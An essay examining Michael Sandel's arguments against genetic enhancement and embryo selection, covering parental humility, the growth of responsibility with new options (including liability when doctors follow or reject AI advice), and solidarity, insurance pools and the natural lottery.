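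Rosa's book opens with an eleven-year-old girl who has saved her pocket money for a fashionable burger and drops it on the floor. The man at the counter gives her another, and it is the best moment of his day. Under the chain's strict new rules, he may not do this, but she can email customer service and might get a voucher. Rosa acknowledges that such rules have good reasons, including treating customers equally and preventing abuse. The same man might also have given a less appealing child nothing. An AI system could apply a kinder rule and approve a free replacement for every crying child, because happy children return as customers. The girl would get the same burger and be just as surprised. Neither burger would be absolutely unbidden, but only the man's would come from somebody who had noticed her and decided to be kind.

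## Humility and the objection to mastery

Sandel could accept Kahane's presumption in favour of control, which is about results. His main argument against designing children is about what designing does to the parents, and it could hold even if every designed child turned out healthy and happy.

### Sandel's argument step by step

A common worry is that enhancement leaves people with less credit for what they do. In his 2002 paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, Sandel imagined a bionic batter whose implanted chips perfect every swing, so that the home runs belong to the inventor. He takes this worry seriously, but sees a deeper danger in what he calls hyperagency, "a Promethean aspiration to remake nature, including human nature, to serve our purposes". This conflates an aim with a condition. It is clearer to call the aim mastery, and to keep "hyperagency" for the condition of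 someone who can control nearly every feature of herself and her situation. A couple choosing among five embryos for a gain of one to three IQ points may already aim at mastery, though nobody yet has that much control.

Sandel does not number his premises, and even Hauskeller finds the argument "not entirely clear". On Hauskeller's reading, which supplies the second step, it goes roughly like this:

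1. Parents who design a child's traits express a drive to mastery.
2. Acting on that drive strengthens it.
3. As the drive grows stronger, it crowds out openness to the unbidden.
4. That openness is a virtue. Parents learn it by raising children they did not choose, and society needs it too.
5. So parents who design their children lose something valuable, and so does a society in which many parents do this.

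As Hauskeller puts it, enhancing another person always harms the one who does it, even though it may not harm the person enhanced. Sandel adds that the drive to mastery would disfigure the relation between parent and child even if it did not make the parents tyrants. A survey finding that designed adults are content would therefore not refute him.

### Accepting love and transforming love

Sandel takes his picture of good parents from May, who presented it in January 2002 in *Council discussion of "The Birth-Mark" by Nathaniel Hawthorne*. In Hawthorne's story, a scientist becomes obsessed with a small birthmark on his wife's cheek and kills her with the potion that removes it. May thought that parents feel a similar pull. He distinguished accepting love, which affirms the child's being, from transforming love, which seeks her well-being. Parents who only accept a child end up neglecting her,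 while love that only transforms "badgers and finally rejects". May said that ambitious parents come to see a child as a flawed product and themselves as "flawed manufacturers".

Sandel adds that we choose our friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but we don't choose our children. He calls parenthood "a school for humility" because parents care so much about someone whose traits they could not pick.

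Transforming love also raises a problem for Sandel. Most people admire parents who pay for piano lessons and tutors, so why not admire parents who pay for better genes? In *Genetic Interventions and the Ethics of Enhancement of Human Beings*, Savulescu argues that there is no relevant moral difference. He imagines a brilliant boy who needs a cheap dietary supplement to stay brilliant. His parents neglect to provide it, and he becomes average. Another couple has an average son whom the same supplement would make brilliant, but they can't be bothered to give it to him. Savulescu thinks both couples act equally wrongly, and that the same would be true if the supplement were a genetic intervention. Upbringing also changes biology. For example, rats that received a lot of mothering showed chemical changes to their DNA.

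Sandel agrees that genetic design resembles "the heavily managed, high-pressure child-rearing that is now common", but concludes that both are at fault. He calls such child-rearing hyperparenting. His examples include parents determined to produce sports champions and the spread of Ritalin. Prescriptions for children and adolescents had tripled in the decade before he wrote, and some students with normal attention spans were buying their classmates' pills to do better in exams. Genetic design and hyperparenting have since moved closer together. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that embryo-screening companies press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

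The resemblance does not settle whether Savulescu should worry more about tutoring or Sandel should worry less about genes. Sandel needs a way to tell when ordinary lessons become hyperparenting, and May's balance suggests that parents have gone too far when they can no longer accept the girl who fails the audition. But some parents who select embryos would pass that test. Selection decides which child will exist, so when they choose, there is no child to reject. A father who picked the embryo with the top score, and then delights in a daughter who is mediocre at everything, has shown both accepting and transforming love. Sandel could reply that paying for a high score makes such delight less likely. That seems plausible, but the children selected this way are still too young for anyone to know.

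### Must a designer want mastery?

In *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?*, the moral philosopher Frances Kamm (2006) questions whether the desire for mastery motivates enhancement at all. In *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, Kurtulmuş (2018) sets out the distinctions that Kamm's criticism relies on. A person can want mastery as a means, as one end among others, or as her only end.

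Most parents who want a better memory for their child presumably want control as a means. They care about the child's life, which lies outside their own will. Someone who also enjoys control for its own sake can still welcome what comes without it, as a keen gardener can be glad of a wildflower she did not plant. Only a person whose only end is control fits Sandel's description, and such people must be rare.

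Hauskeller replies that an action can express the drive to mastery without being motivated by it. *Moral Enhancement*, a 2008 paper about people who alter their own moral dispositions, similarly grants that any voluntary enhancement involves some unwillingness to accept the given, even if the person is unaware of it. But the paper questions whether that unwillingness is a reason to refrain from enhancement.

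This reply saves Sandel's first step by making mastery very common. A surgeon who repairs a cleft palate is also unwilling to accept the given. The campaign that eradicated smallpox aimed at complete control over one part of nature, and hardly anyone thinks it made the vaccinators arrogant. Sandel answers that medicine restores natural capacities. That may distinguish medicine from enhancement, but it doesn't show that they come from different dispositions. Savulescu argues that health matters because it lets us live well, and on that view a doctor and an enhancer want the same thing. In *An Interview with Michael Sandel* (2021), Sandel directed his objection at "unbridled mastery and dominion". The word "unbridled" makes the fault one of excess, so a parent could use the technology without committing it.

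Kahane thinks Sandel has mistaken mastery for wilfulness. A wilful person rejects every limit on her will, including standards of good and bad, whereas a parent who seeks mastery to do good accepts those standards, because she has to find out what would benefit the child. Kahane adds that parents who only wanted to assert an arbitrary will would choose traits at random, and so copy the natural lottery.

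The last point is clever but unconvincing. A more likely example of a wilful parent is the failed tennis player who wants his child to be a champion. He believes winning is good, but he has taken his idea of the child's good from his own disappointment. Kahane's distinction is a good defence of parents who honestly ask what would be good for their child, but not of this father. Kahane would say the father's shallow values are at fault, and that we should try to change them directly rather than ban the technology.

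*Human Enhancement Ethics* (Bostrom and Savulescu, 2008) summarizes a more exact account of hubris by the philosopher Tony Coady. On his account, people who object to "playing God" suspect an unjustified confidence in human knowledge, power and virtue. Whether parents are guilty of hubris then depends partly on what they believe about the test. A couple who start planning for Harvard are overconfident, but a couple can hope for a small gain without overconfidence if they know that a selected child's IQ may differ from the prediction by nearly 20 points.

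### Does the drive grow with use?

Bostrom and Savulescu call the loss of openness "a contingent and speculative psychological effect" of enhancement. They can imagine an enhanced woman who knows that she would be nothing without nature, God or fortune. They joke that memory pills should carry a warning of dry mouth, skin rashes and "loss of openness to the unbidden".

The bioethicist Allen Buchanan, whom Hauskeller quotes, argues that even in a heavily enhanced world, much would remain beyond our control, so we would still have many occasions for humility. Hauskeller answers that people might keep meeting things they did not choose but become less inclined to appreciate them, so the occasions are not what matters. This is a fair answer, but it is a prediction about psychology.

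Contraception gives some evidence against the prediction. It let parents control how many children they had and when, a far bigger change than two IQ points, yet it is hard to believe that parents who plan a pregnancy accept the baby less readily than those who don't. Tutoring and stimulants support Sandel better, because parents seem to want more of them as they get more. But the cause may be competition. When half the class has a tutor, a mother with no desire for control may hire one so that her son doesn't fall behind. If so, changing parents' attitudes would not be enough, and schools and universities would also need to change how they select students.

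### Is openness a virtue, and do parents have to teach it to themselves?

Some defenders of enhancement deny that humility is worth having. Hauskeller quotes the philosopher John Harris, who does not regard it as a virtue, and the transhumanist Max More, who complains that people on their knees "cannot walk forward". They object to abasement before God, whereas Sandel asks people to tolerate surprise and discord and to "rein in the impulse to control". Hauskeller also mentions Norvin Richards, who describes humility as the ability to resist the temptation to think too highly of oneself, which does not require religious belief.

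It is less clear that people must learn humility by having children whose genes they did not choose. Kahane points out that this view implausibly implies that people without children have a deficient sense of reality. Science also teaches people that the world is as it is, whatever they want. When parenthood does teach openness, he thinks the lesson comes from the child's developing will and hardly from traits like eye colour.

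Kahane also asks why we don't introduce more unpredictability if it is so instructive. We could draw lots for spouses, or make contraception compulsory but randomly unreliable. Nobody thinks that parental love suffers because we do neither. Sandel can answer that a virtue may need some exposure to chance but not as much as possible, though he would then have to explain why natural conception provides about the right amount. Kahane suspects that his opponents are attached to a "familiar kind of unpredictability" and afraid of an unfamiliar future.

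He also suggests that opposing enhancement is itself an attempt at mastery, since it tries to control technology and other people. This argument is somewhat persuasive against a ban, but much less so against a couple who decline the test, because they are limiting only their own control.

### Can a bad disposition make an act wrong?

Kamm argues that even if Sandel is right about the designers' character, it doesn't follow that designing is wrong. Her example is a scientist who looks for a cure for congenital blindness solely because he wants mastery over nature. He might not be admirable, but he is still allowed to find the cure.

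Sandel replied in his 2007 book that Kamm had missed his point. As Kurtulmuş reports it, Sandel denies claiming that everyone who uses enhancement wants mastery, or that this motive is a sin no benefit could outweigh. He worries that enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being" endangers goods that belong to social practices, such as unconditional love in parenting. He also thinks it endangers freedom, because people who change their nature to fit the world, instead of changing the world, suffer "the deepest form of disempowerment".

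Kurtulmuş thinks Kamm has shown that Sandel fails to prove enhancement wrong. He argues that a loss to parental love is a disadvantage we can weigh against enhancement's benefits, as long as we don't define disadvantages too narrowly. Sandel's objection therefore keeps more force than it may seem to. If a child stands to gain only two IQ points, even a small loss of acceptance could outweigh that gain.

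Kurtulmuş wants to keep the point about changing ourselves to fit the world, but he rebuilds it as a point about identity. He borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a pill would make you want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would guarantee you a more satisfied life. Kurtulmuş thinks you should obviously refuse it. Someone ready to give up any commitment for more satisfaction would hardly have an identity to preserve. The same may apply to an attractive enhancement. A father who takes a pill that raises his IQ beyond the human range might become absorbed in number theory and lose interest in playing with his daughter.

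This is a good reason for some adults to refuse some pills. But Kurtulmuş acknowledges that it does not apply to enhancing future generations. An embryo has no commitments to lose, so the part of Sandel's argument that Kurtulmuş preserves does not apply to the parents Sandel had in mind.

### When parents let a system choose

The argument from humility objects to parents seeking mastery over their children, but in IVF the parents often don't choose the embryo. An embryologist picks the one most likely to lead to a birth, and some clinics now use AI for this. Since nobody is aiming at a particular kind of baby, the AI gives parents no more mastery than they had before. They also gain little from it, since the AI tools did no better than embryologists in randomized trials, according to King's Global Affairs (2026), in *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway*.

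Parents who tell the system to find the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence have handed over the calculation but kept the aim, so they are still exercising mastery, though indirectly. A man who instructs a broker to make him rich wants money as much as a man who picks his own shares. He may even learn less about the limits of his power, because the broker deals with the difficulties for him.

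Parents who say "choose whichever is best" are deferring to a company's idea of a good child, even if they seem humbler for not trusting their own judgement. The company Nucleus offers predictions of height, body mass index and intelligence, and says it helps parents "have your best baby", according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Sandel told Balint, speaking of markets, that when a society outsources its moral judgements the questions "will be decided elsewhere, out of public view", and the same would happen here. Deferring to a company is also different from being open to whatever child they get, since parents who were open to any healthy child would have no use for the rest of the ranking. If parents who had deferred to the company were then disappointed by their daughter, they might feel like customers with a faulty product, which is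 no closer to accepting love than May's flawed manufacturer.

Some patients do not want to defer in this way. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* (2026) describes a survey of 200 fertility patients in which 46% trusted reproductive care informed by AI, and patients wanted to know why a system had ranked one embryo above another. On Coady's account, a couple who accept a ranking without asking why can be guilty of hubris, because they have unjustified confidence in the system's knowledge instead of their own. So a couple can show hubris without the wish to stay in control that such questions may seem to express.

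A case from *AI-assisted IVF company websites* (2026) is harder for Sandel. Suppose a model favours embryos with some non-medical genetic trait because that trait predicts successful implantation. The clinic does not tell the parents, who had wanted no such selection. Their child has been picked partly for a trait, just as if they had ordered it, yet they never sought mastery over her traits, and the clinic only wanted more births. If the harm of design lies in the designer's character, it is hard to find here. Sandel could say that a society that lets systems rank its embryos already has the wrong habit of mind, but that would be a criticism of institutions and would no longer concern the parents' humility.

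Choosing a school is different, because the child already exists and can object. Parents who ask a system which school is most likely to get their daughter into medicine are hyperparenting with less effort. But delegating the choice can also make an ambitious parent less controlling. Suppose a father badly wants his daughter to attend his old school, but the system takes account of what she enjoys and recommends the ordinary one down the road. If he follows the advice, he gives up his own plan for her sake, which takes some humility.

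The risk is that parents will try to control more of their children's lives because asking an AI is so easy. Hiring a tutor costs money and may start a family argument, which gives parents a reason to limit how much they intervene. A mother who would never have paid a consultant to choose her son's friends might ask a system that is already open on her phone.

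## How more choice brings more responsibility

Sandel thinks the bigger problem with enhancement is "the explosion, not the erosion, of responsibility". The bionic batter illustrated the worry about erosion, that enhancement leaves people less responsible for what they do. A system that can choose a child's friends could make parents responsible for more. A mother who has such a system on her phone may decide that her son's friends are his own business. If he then gets into trouble with the friends he found for himself, his father may ask why she didn't use the system, a question that would have made no sense before it existed.

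Sandel gives the example of a basketball player who misses a rebound. His coach can now blame him for being out of position, and in the future may blame him for being too short. Sandel says that drugs have already changed what players expect of each other, and that on some teams players criticize anyone who takes the field without stimulants for "playing naked". Parents would likewise have to answer for choosing the wrong traits for their children, or for failing to choose at all. Sandel argues that if we think nature, God or luck made us what we are, we are not wholly responsible for it.

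### From option to pressure

The process Sandel describes has four steps:

1. A new option appears, such as a treatment that makes children taller.
2. Anyone who knows about the option and doesn't take it has now declined it.
3. If things go badly, other people can blame him for declining.
4. People who expect to be blamed feel pressure to take the option, even if they wish it had never existed.

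The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended the second step in his 1982 paper *Is More Choice Better than Less?* Standard economics assumes that an extra option cannot make anyone worse off, because a person who doesn't want it can ignore it. Dworkin rejects this assumption, according to course notes from Pomona College. One of his cases is prenatal testing, which can show that a fetus has Down's syndrome. Where abortion is legal, the parents can then end the pregnancy, so having a child with the syndrome is more a matter of choice than it used to be. A couple who would welcome any child can refuse the test, but they will still have had the choice.

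An economist who helped teach the Pomona class added another example. Once birth control and abortion were available, people held women responsible for deciding whether to have a child conceived outside marriage, and men came under much less pressure to marry. The notes leave open whether women ended up worse off, but the example shows that giving one person an option can also release someone else from an obligation.

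The third step is the weakest. We can ask a person for the reasons behind his choice, but he deserves blame only if he ought to have chosen differently. A player who turned down growth hormone because he didn't want years of injections has a good reason. The coach could fairly blame him only if players owed their team a taller body. Sandel might answer that once most players have had the treatment, refusing it will look unprofessional. The example of stimulants suggests that he is right about how people will behave, but it doesn't show that the blame is fair.

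More responsibility can be worth accepting. Doctors once regarded childbed fever as a misfortune. When they learned that washing their hands prevented most cases, a doctor who didn't wash became responsible for deaths that nobody would have blamed on him before. That was a heavy new burden, but it would be perverse to wish it away. So Sandel needs to show that the burden of the new responsibilities outweighs the value of the new options, or that the responsibilities fall on the wrong people.

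### Danaher on unfair burdens

The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Human Enhancement, Social Solidarity and the Distribution of Responsibility*, tries to show when such burdens are unfair. He starts with an example from the philosopher Saskia Nagel. If a worker with normal concentration does his best in a very stressful job and still falls short, no one can blame him. But once he can take modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake and alert, people might blame him for not taking it. Nagel worries mostly about the effect on the worker himself, who has more decisions to make and more to regret.

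Danaher explains why blame would probably follow. Psychologists find that people blame someone more when they think he controlled the outcome, and that they blame others more readily than themselves. Philosophers and courts also trace responsibility back to earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits a pedestrian, but we hold him responsible because he chose earlier to drink or to drive. Courts can treat a driver with epilepsy or diabetes the same way if he skipped his medication. Each new enhancement can add another earlier moment when someone could have prevented the harm.

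Negligence law could have the same effect. Under the *Bolam* test in England and Wales, a doctor must follow a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. If such doctors came to think that surgeons should always take a drug that steadies attention before operating, a surgeon who refused it could be negligent, even if she operated as well as she had the year before.

An earlier post on Danaher's blog, *Nagel on the Burden of Enhancement (Part Two)* (2013), points out a limit to this argument. A drowsy driver who causes an accident could have taken modafinil, but he could also have stayed at home. He would have been to blame even before the drug existed, because neglecting one easy way to avoid an accident is enough to make him responsible. New options therefore add the most responsibility where people previously had no reasonable way to avoid the bad outcome. Inborn traits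 are such a case, which is why Sandel's short basketball player is a good example.

Danaher accepts that the law may ask surgeons and drivers to reduce the risks they create, but argues that the burden can still be unfair. He borrows a case from the philosopher Andrew Sepielli. Suppose nobody can produce foie gras humanely and the state rightly bans it. The ban is harder on a man who happens to love foie gras than on one who never liked it, though neither has a better character. Similarly, having to take pills is harder on a surgeon with an irrational dread of them than on an equally caring colleague who doesn't mind them. The diabetic driver's case is stronger, because he did not choose his disease, while the surgeon could have chosen another job.

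Danaher suggests two ways to lighten such burdens. Society could compensate the people who carry them, for example with fuel vouchers or free car repairs for the driver. Surgeons' pay and status arguably compensate them already. Other people could also take on part of the burden. A hospital could share liability if it failed to remind surgeons to take the drug, and carmakers could be required to build cars that won't start until the driver has taken his medication. These are sensible answers to unfair burdens, but they do little to relieve regret, such as that of a driver who has killed someone.

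Danaher thinks parents are unlikely to face legal blame for declining to enhance a child, because the link between their decision and any later harm is weak and most people value reproductive freedom. If parents did face such blame, he would have the state offer them benefits and free access to the technology. But free access would also take away one of their best excuses, that they couldn't afford it.

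The law on wrongful birth mostly supports Danaher's prediction. In these suits, parents of a child with a serious condition sue a doctor or laboratory for depriving them of a choice by failing to give them information that would have let them avoid the birth. In 1980 a California appeals court heard the case of a girl with Tay-Sachs disease, whose parents had been wrongly reassured by a carrier test. The court remarked that parents who knowingly went ahead with such a birth might themselves be liable to the child. The following year, California barred children from bringing such suits against their parents. Legislators can therefore protect parents from legal liability for their choice, but not from being blamed by relatives.

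### What choosing does to parents

Parents may blame themselves even if nobody else does. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, analysed interviews with nineteen parents whose babies had died after a decision to limit life support. The nine American parents had made the decision themselves, while doctors had made it for the ten French parents. The American parents commonly spoke of guilt, and one said she felt she had "played a part in an execution". None of the French parents expressed guilt.

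The two groups also differed in other ways, for example in that the American parents dealt with medical teams that changed more often. So Botti and colleagues ran three experiments, mostly with undergraduates at Cornell. The students imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby with a brain haemorrhage. Some chose whether to withdraw her treatment, and others read that the doctors had decided. All then rated negative feelings such as distress and guilt on a scale from 1 to 9.

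| Experiment | Parents chose | Doctors chose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Doctors explained both options | 7.35 | 6.61 |
| 1. Doctors did not mention the alternative | not tested | 7.53 |
| 2. Doctors continued treatment, which most choosers rejected | 6.97 | 6.25 |
| 3. Doctors explained both options | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| 3. Doctors added that nothing else could be done | 6.81 | 6.89 |

When the doctors explained both options, choosing made people feel 0.7 to 1 point worse. Botti and colleagues think people suffer more when they see themselves as the cause of the death. Doubt about the decision doesn't seem to be the reason, because in the first experiment the choosers were more confident than the others that the decision was right.

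They tested this explanation in the third experiment by having doctors say they thought only withdrawal made sense. The gap disappeared, which fits the explanation. But this was partly because the people who had not chosen felt worse, so the result is weaker evidence that the doctors' words comforted the people who had chosen.

The students who chose hated having to, rating how much they liked it at 1.6 out of 9 in the first experiment. Yet they averaged only 2.7 when asked how much they would rather have left the decision to the doctors. Real parents were ambivalent too, and some in France were upset that nobody had asked them.

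These results support Nagel's claim that choosing can be a burden. They support Sandel less, because in both groups someone decided the baby's fate rather than leaving it to chance. The parents felt better when a doctor made the decision after explaining the alternatives. This suggests that people can escape some of the burden by handing a decision to someone they trust, and an AI system might take over that role.

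### When a doctor overrules the machine

When an AI adviser is cheap and accurate, people lose the common excuses that they couldn't have known or that finding out would have cost too much. Medicine is an early test of whether this makes ignorance inexcusable, because patients can sue their doctors.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case didn't mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. When an AI system had also missed the bleeding, half did. When the AI had found it, nearly three-quarters did, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake.

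Jurors were more lenient when they were told about the AI's mistakes. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they were told how often the system wrongly cleared a scan. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, suspects that without this information people think of AI as magic.

The way the radiologist worked also mattered. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gave a similar case to 282 people. According to Penn State, nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who had read the scan only once, while 53% faulted one who had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors seem more forgiving of a mistake when they can see that the doctor used her own judgement.

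Juries might also punish doctors for following AI advice that departs from normal practice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this with a case about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or an unusual dose, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. These are the averages for 1,202 American adults:

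| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Ratings of the doctor were about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whether that dose was standard or unusual. The effect was modest, and even the doctor who gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice scored above the midpoint of 4. Among 1,358 German adults, the AI's support raised ratings by 0.3 points for the standard dose and by almost nothing for the unusual one. The 248 German physicians in the study, who stood in for the experts German courts appoint, also thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it.

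All these experiments begin with a patient who came to harm. A radiologist who rightly ignores a false alarm will probably never face a jury, so she gets no credit. Doctors have to decide before they know whether the AI is right. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI advice in medical emergencies, twelve participants ignored the recommendations, but a surgical resident said they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in real time.

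Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 American physicians about an AI tool that recommends drugs, and found that unclear liability could lead them to avoid using it. Avoiding the tool may protect them for now, but *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, a review of cancer care, predicts that AI may become part of the standard of care. Under a rule like *Bolam*, a doctor could then be negligent for not consulting it.

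### Does responsibility disappear when a machine decides?

Relying on AI could instead leave nobody responsible, because nobody decided. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided the fault for a harm among the victim, the user of an AI system, the organization that deployed it and the system itself. A third of them assigned some blame to the AI. The experimenters then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Much of the AI's share often went to the user and the victim.

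So when blame couldn't stay with the machine, some of it went to the person who had been harmed. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible when an AI system contributes to a bad outcome. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

An AI that advises a person adds to her responsibilities, because she now has to accept or reject its advice. If the AI decides for her instead, she loses a choice, but somebody still chose to install the system and set its aims. Her share of the blame should then shrink and theirs should grow, though the mock jurors' behaviour suggests that this won't happen by itself.

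### One couple, three stages

Suppose a couple is having IVF and one of them has schizophrenia. As in the earlier example, selecting among about four embryos would lower their child's risk of the illness from 7.95% to 6.43%. They have a daughter, who develops schizophrenia at twenty.

If no test existed, her parents might still feel guilty, since they knew the illness ran in the family. But nobody could ask them why they had chosen this embryo, because they could not have known which embryo had a lower risk.

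Now suppose the clinic offered a test and the couple declined it. They turned down a reduction of 1.5 percentage points in their child's risk of schizophrenia, or one case avoided for every 66 couples who take the test, and this is a reason for very little blame. The girl's grandmother may think the test would have given her a healthy grandchild. In hindsight that seems likely, but only because any other embryo would probably have grown into a person without schizophrenia. The daughter is in an odd position to complain, because she would not have been born if her parents had picked a different embryo.

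In the third stage, an AI system uses the same test to recommend one embryo, and the parents choose another that the embryologist preferred. The recommendation doesn't make the test more accurate, so they have still given up only about 1.5 points. But they have now gone against advice, and if the grandmother thinks like the mock jurors, she will blame them more than if they had never taken the test. If they had followed the advice and the daughter had fallen ill anyway, they could at least have said that they did what the system recommended. They might still have felt, as the American parents did, that the choice was theirs.

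The clinic could spare them that by letting the system decide and explaining the options to them afterwards. Botti's experiments suggest that they might then feel less distress, but also that many couples would not want to give up the decision. If the clinic leaves the choice to them, it should show both percentages next to the recommendation, so that the couple, and later the grandmother, can see how little was at stake.

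## Solidarity and the natural lottery

Whoever the grandmother blames, somebody has to pay for her granddaughter's care, perhaps for decades. Sandel's remaining argument concerns strangers' willingness to help with that cost. He thinks they help partly because they see health and talent as the results of a natural lottery, in which nobody chooses what she is born with. If parents replaced the lottery with design, he expects that people would share less. The philosopher Harry Brighouse, who taught Sandel's book to his students, reads solidarity as the most important of the values it defends.

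In the *Atlantic* essay, Sandel moves quickly from insurance to the welfare of the poor, as though the same reason supported both. But people buy insurance because they don't know what will happen to them, whereas on his account they support the poor because they think their own success was lucky. A reliable medical test could remove that uncertainty without changing what they think about luck, so the two arguments need separate treatment.

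### What a test does to an insurance pool

Suppose each of 1,000 people might lose $100,000 through illness in a given year. Half face a 2% risk and half a 10% risk, but nobody knows who is in which half. An insurer can expect ten losses from the low-risk half and fifty from the high-risk half, a total of $6 million. Leaving aside its own costs, it charges everyone $6,000.

Then a test shows who is at low risk and who is at high risk. A low-risk woman now knows that her expected loss is only 2,000. She might pay a little more than that for peace of mind, but hardly three times as much, so she leaves. When all the low-risk people have left, the other 500 have to cover fifty losses between them, and each pays 10,000.

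The test has not changed anyone's health, and there are still sixty losses a year. But people used to share the risk of belonging to the unlucky half, and now they bear it alone. With perfect prediction, there would be no risk left to insure. Sixty people would know they were about to lose 100,000 each, and the other 940 would have no reason to join them in a pool.

It also matters who sees the results. In *Genetic Information, Life Insurance, and Social Justice*, O'Neill (2006) distinguishes mutual insurance, in which people pay according to the risk they bring, from solidaristic insurance, in which they pay by some other rule, such as ability to pay. Most life insurance is mutual, and Britain's National Health Service is solidaristic. A mutual scheme is stable only if customers and insurers know roughly the same things. If a man knows that he will probably die young and his insurer doesn't,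 he can buy a lot of cover cheaply. His family's claim takes more out of the pool than he paid in, so the insurer raises its prices. Healthier customers then leave and prices have to rise again, a process actuaries call adverse selection.

| Who knows the risks? | Low-risk half | High-risk half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Pays 6,000 | Pays 6,000 |
| Customers only | Mostly goes uninsured | Pays 10,000 |
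| Customers and insurers | Pays 2,000 | Pays 10,000 |
| Everybody, but all must join at one price | Pays 6,000 | Pays 6,000 |

Showing insurers genetic test results prevents adverse selection, but some people then pay more because of genes they did not choose. Keeping the results private doesn't fully protect these people. As O'Neill notes, the British rules of 2006 let people volunteer a good result to get a lower premium. If enough people did so, insurers could assume that anyone who didn't had a bad result.

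Huntington's disease offers a real-world test of whether people act on knowledge of their genetic risk. A mutation in a single gene causes this fatal brain disease, which usually begins in middle age and leads to years of dependence on carers. *Genetic Adverse Selection* (2010), by the economist Emily Oster and colleagues, found that carriers of the mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance. Among people from affected families who had taken the genetic test, those with the mutation were more likely to own this insurance than those without it.

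This is good evidence that people who expect to become ill buy more insurance. It doesn't show that healthy people leave, which is the part Sandel describes. Huntington's is also too rare for its carriers to raise everyone's premiums much. A test that predicted illness as accurately across the whole population could do far more damage, but polygenic scores are nowhere near that accurate.

A compulsory pool can survive however much people learn about their genetic risks, because nobody can leave it or buy extra cover. So the argument about information counts against relying on voluntary insurance, but has little force against genetic knowledge itself. But compulsion needs political support. Before the test, all 1,000 people have a reason to vote for a rule that keeps everyone in at 6,000. After it, half of them would save 4,000 a year if the rule were dropped, so their votes may depend on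 what they think they owe to people with worse luck.

### Undeserved talents and meritocratic pride

Sandel thinks the best reason successful people owe something to the least advantaged is that talent is good fortune. Successful people are therefore not entitled to everything their talents earn on the market, and ought to share those earnings with people who lack such talents through no fault of their own.

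This is close to the view of the American liberal philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that nobody deserves greater natural abilities or a better starting place in society. He thought justice concerns what institutions do with the results of the natural lottery, so the lottery is not unjust in itself. He proposed allowing economic inequalities only if they benefit the people who have least.

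But Rawls did not think we should leave talents to chance. Sandel himself quotes Rawls's remark that it is "in the interest of each to have greater natural assets", and that people agreeing on the terms of their society would want the best genetic endowment for their descendants. So we can consistently regard talents as undeserved and try to improve them.

People also do not necessarily owe others what they do not deserve. Nobody deserves two healthy kidneys, yet most people think the state may not take one. Nozick made this kind of objection to Rawls, and Sandel made a related one in his 1982 book *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice*. He argued that even if my talents are not fully mine, it does not follow that society has a claim to them, unless we already belong to a community whose members share. *Self-Made Men and Man-Made Selves* (2012) raises a similar objection to Sandel, that he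 does not explain why we should privilege an ethic of sharing. The natural lottery undermines one excuse for keeping everything, that I earned it all by myself, but it does not supply a reason to share.

Sandel's claim about motives could still be true. He predicts that without a sense of luck, successful people would be even more inclined to see themselves as self-made and the poor as "simply unfit". Brighouse, in the discussion below his 2007 post, was puzzled that Sandel did not acknowledge other social forces already weakening solidarity.

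Sandel took up those forces in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), where his argument barely relies on genetics. For decades, he argues, politicians on the left and right told people that they could rise as far as their talent and effort would take them. Those who rose concluded that they deserved their success and, by implication, that those who didn't rise deserved their failure. He thinks this pride and the humiliation it causes contributed to the populist revolt of 2016. A fairer contest would not end the humiliation, because the losers could no longer say that the contest was rigged. One of his remedies is to admit students to elite universities partly by lottery.

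The book weakens his earlier prediction in one respect. Meritocratic pride grew among people whose genes nobody had designed, so the natural lottery keeps people humble only if something reminds them of it. Genetic design might make such reminders less convincing, but they have not worked very well even without it.

### Do people share more when success is luck?

In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020), the economists Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden report an experiment that bears on Sandel's psychological premise. They hired pairs of workers online and gave one worker in each pair six dollars and the other nothing. Members of the public in the United States and Norway then decided whether to transfer some of the money to the unpaid worker. Some learned that a lottery had picked the winner, while others learned that the more productive worker had won.

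In both countries, spectators left much more inequality in place when productivity had determined pay than when luck had. About two in five treated unequal pay as fair if it came from better work and unfair if it came from luck. But Americans were about twice as likely as Norwegians to let even the lottery winner keep everything, and Norwegians were about twice as likely to split the money equally even when productivity differed. In *Fairness Across the World* (2025), Almås, Cappelen and colleagues extended the research to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. People again cared more about the cause of an inequality than about the cost of reducing it. People in different countries disagreed mainly about whether inequality caused by luck is unfair.

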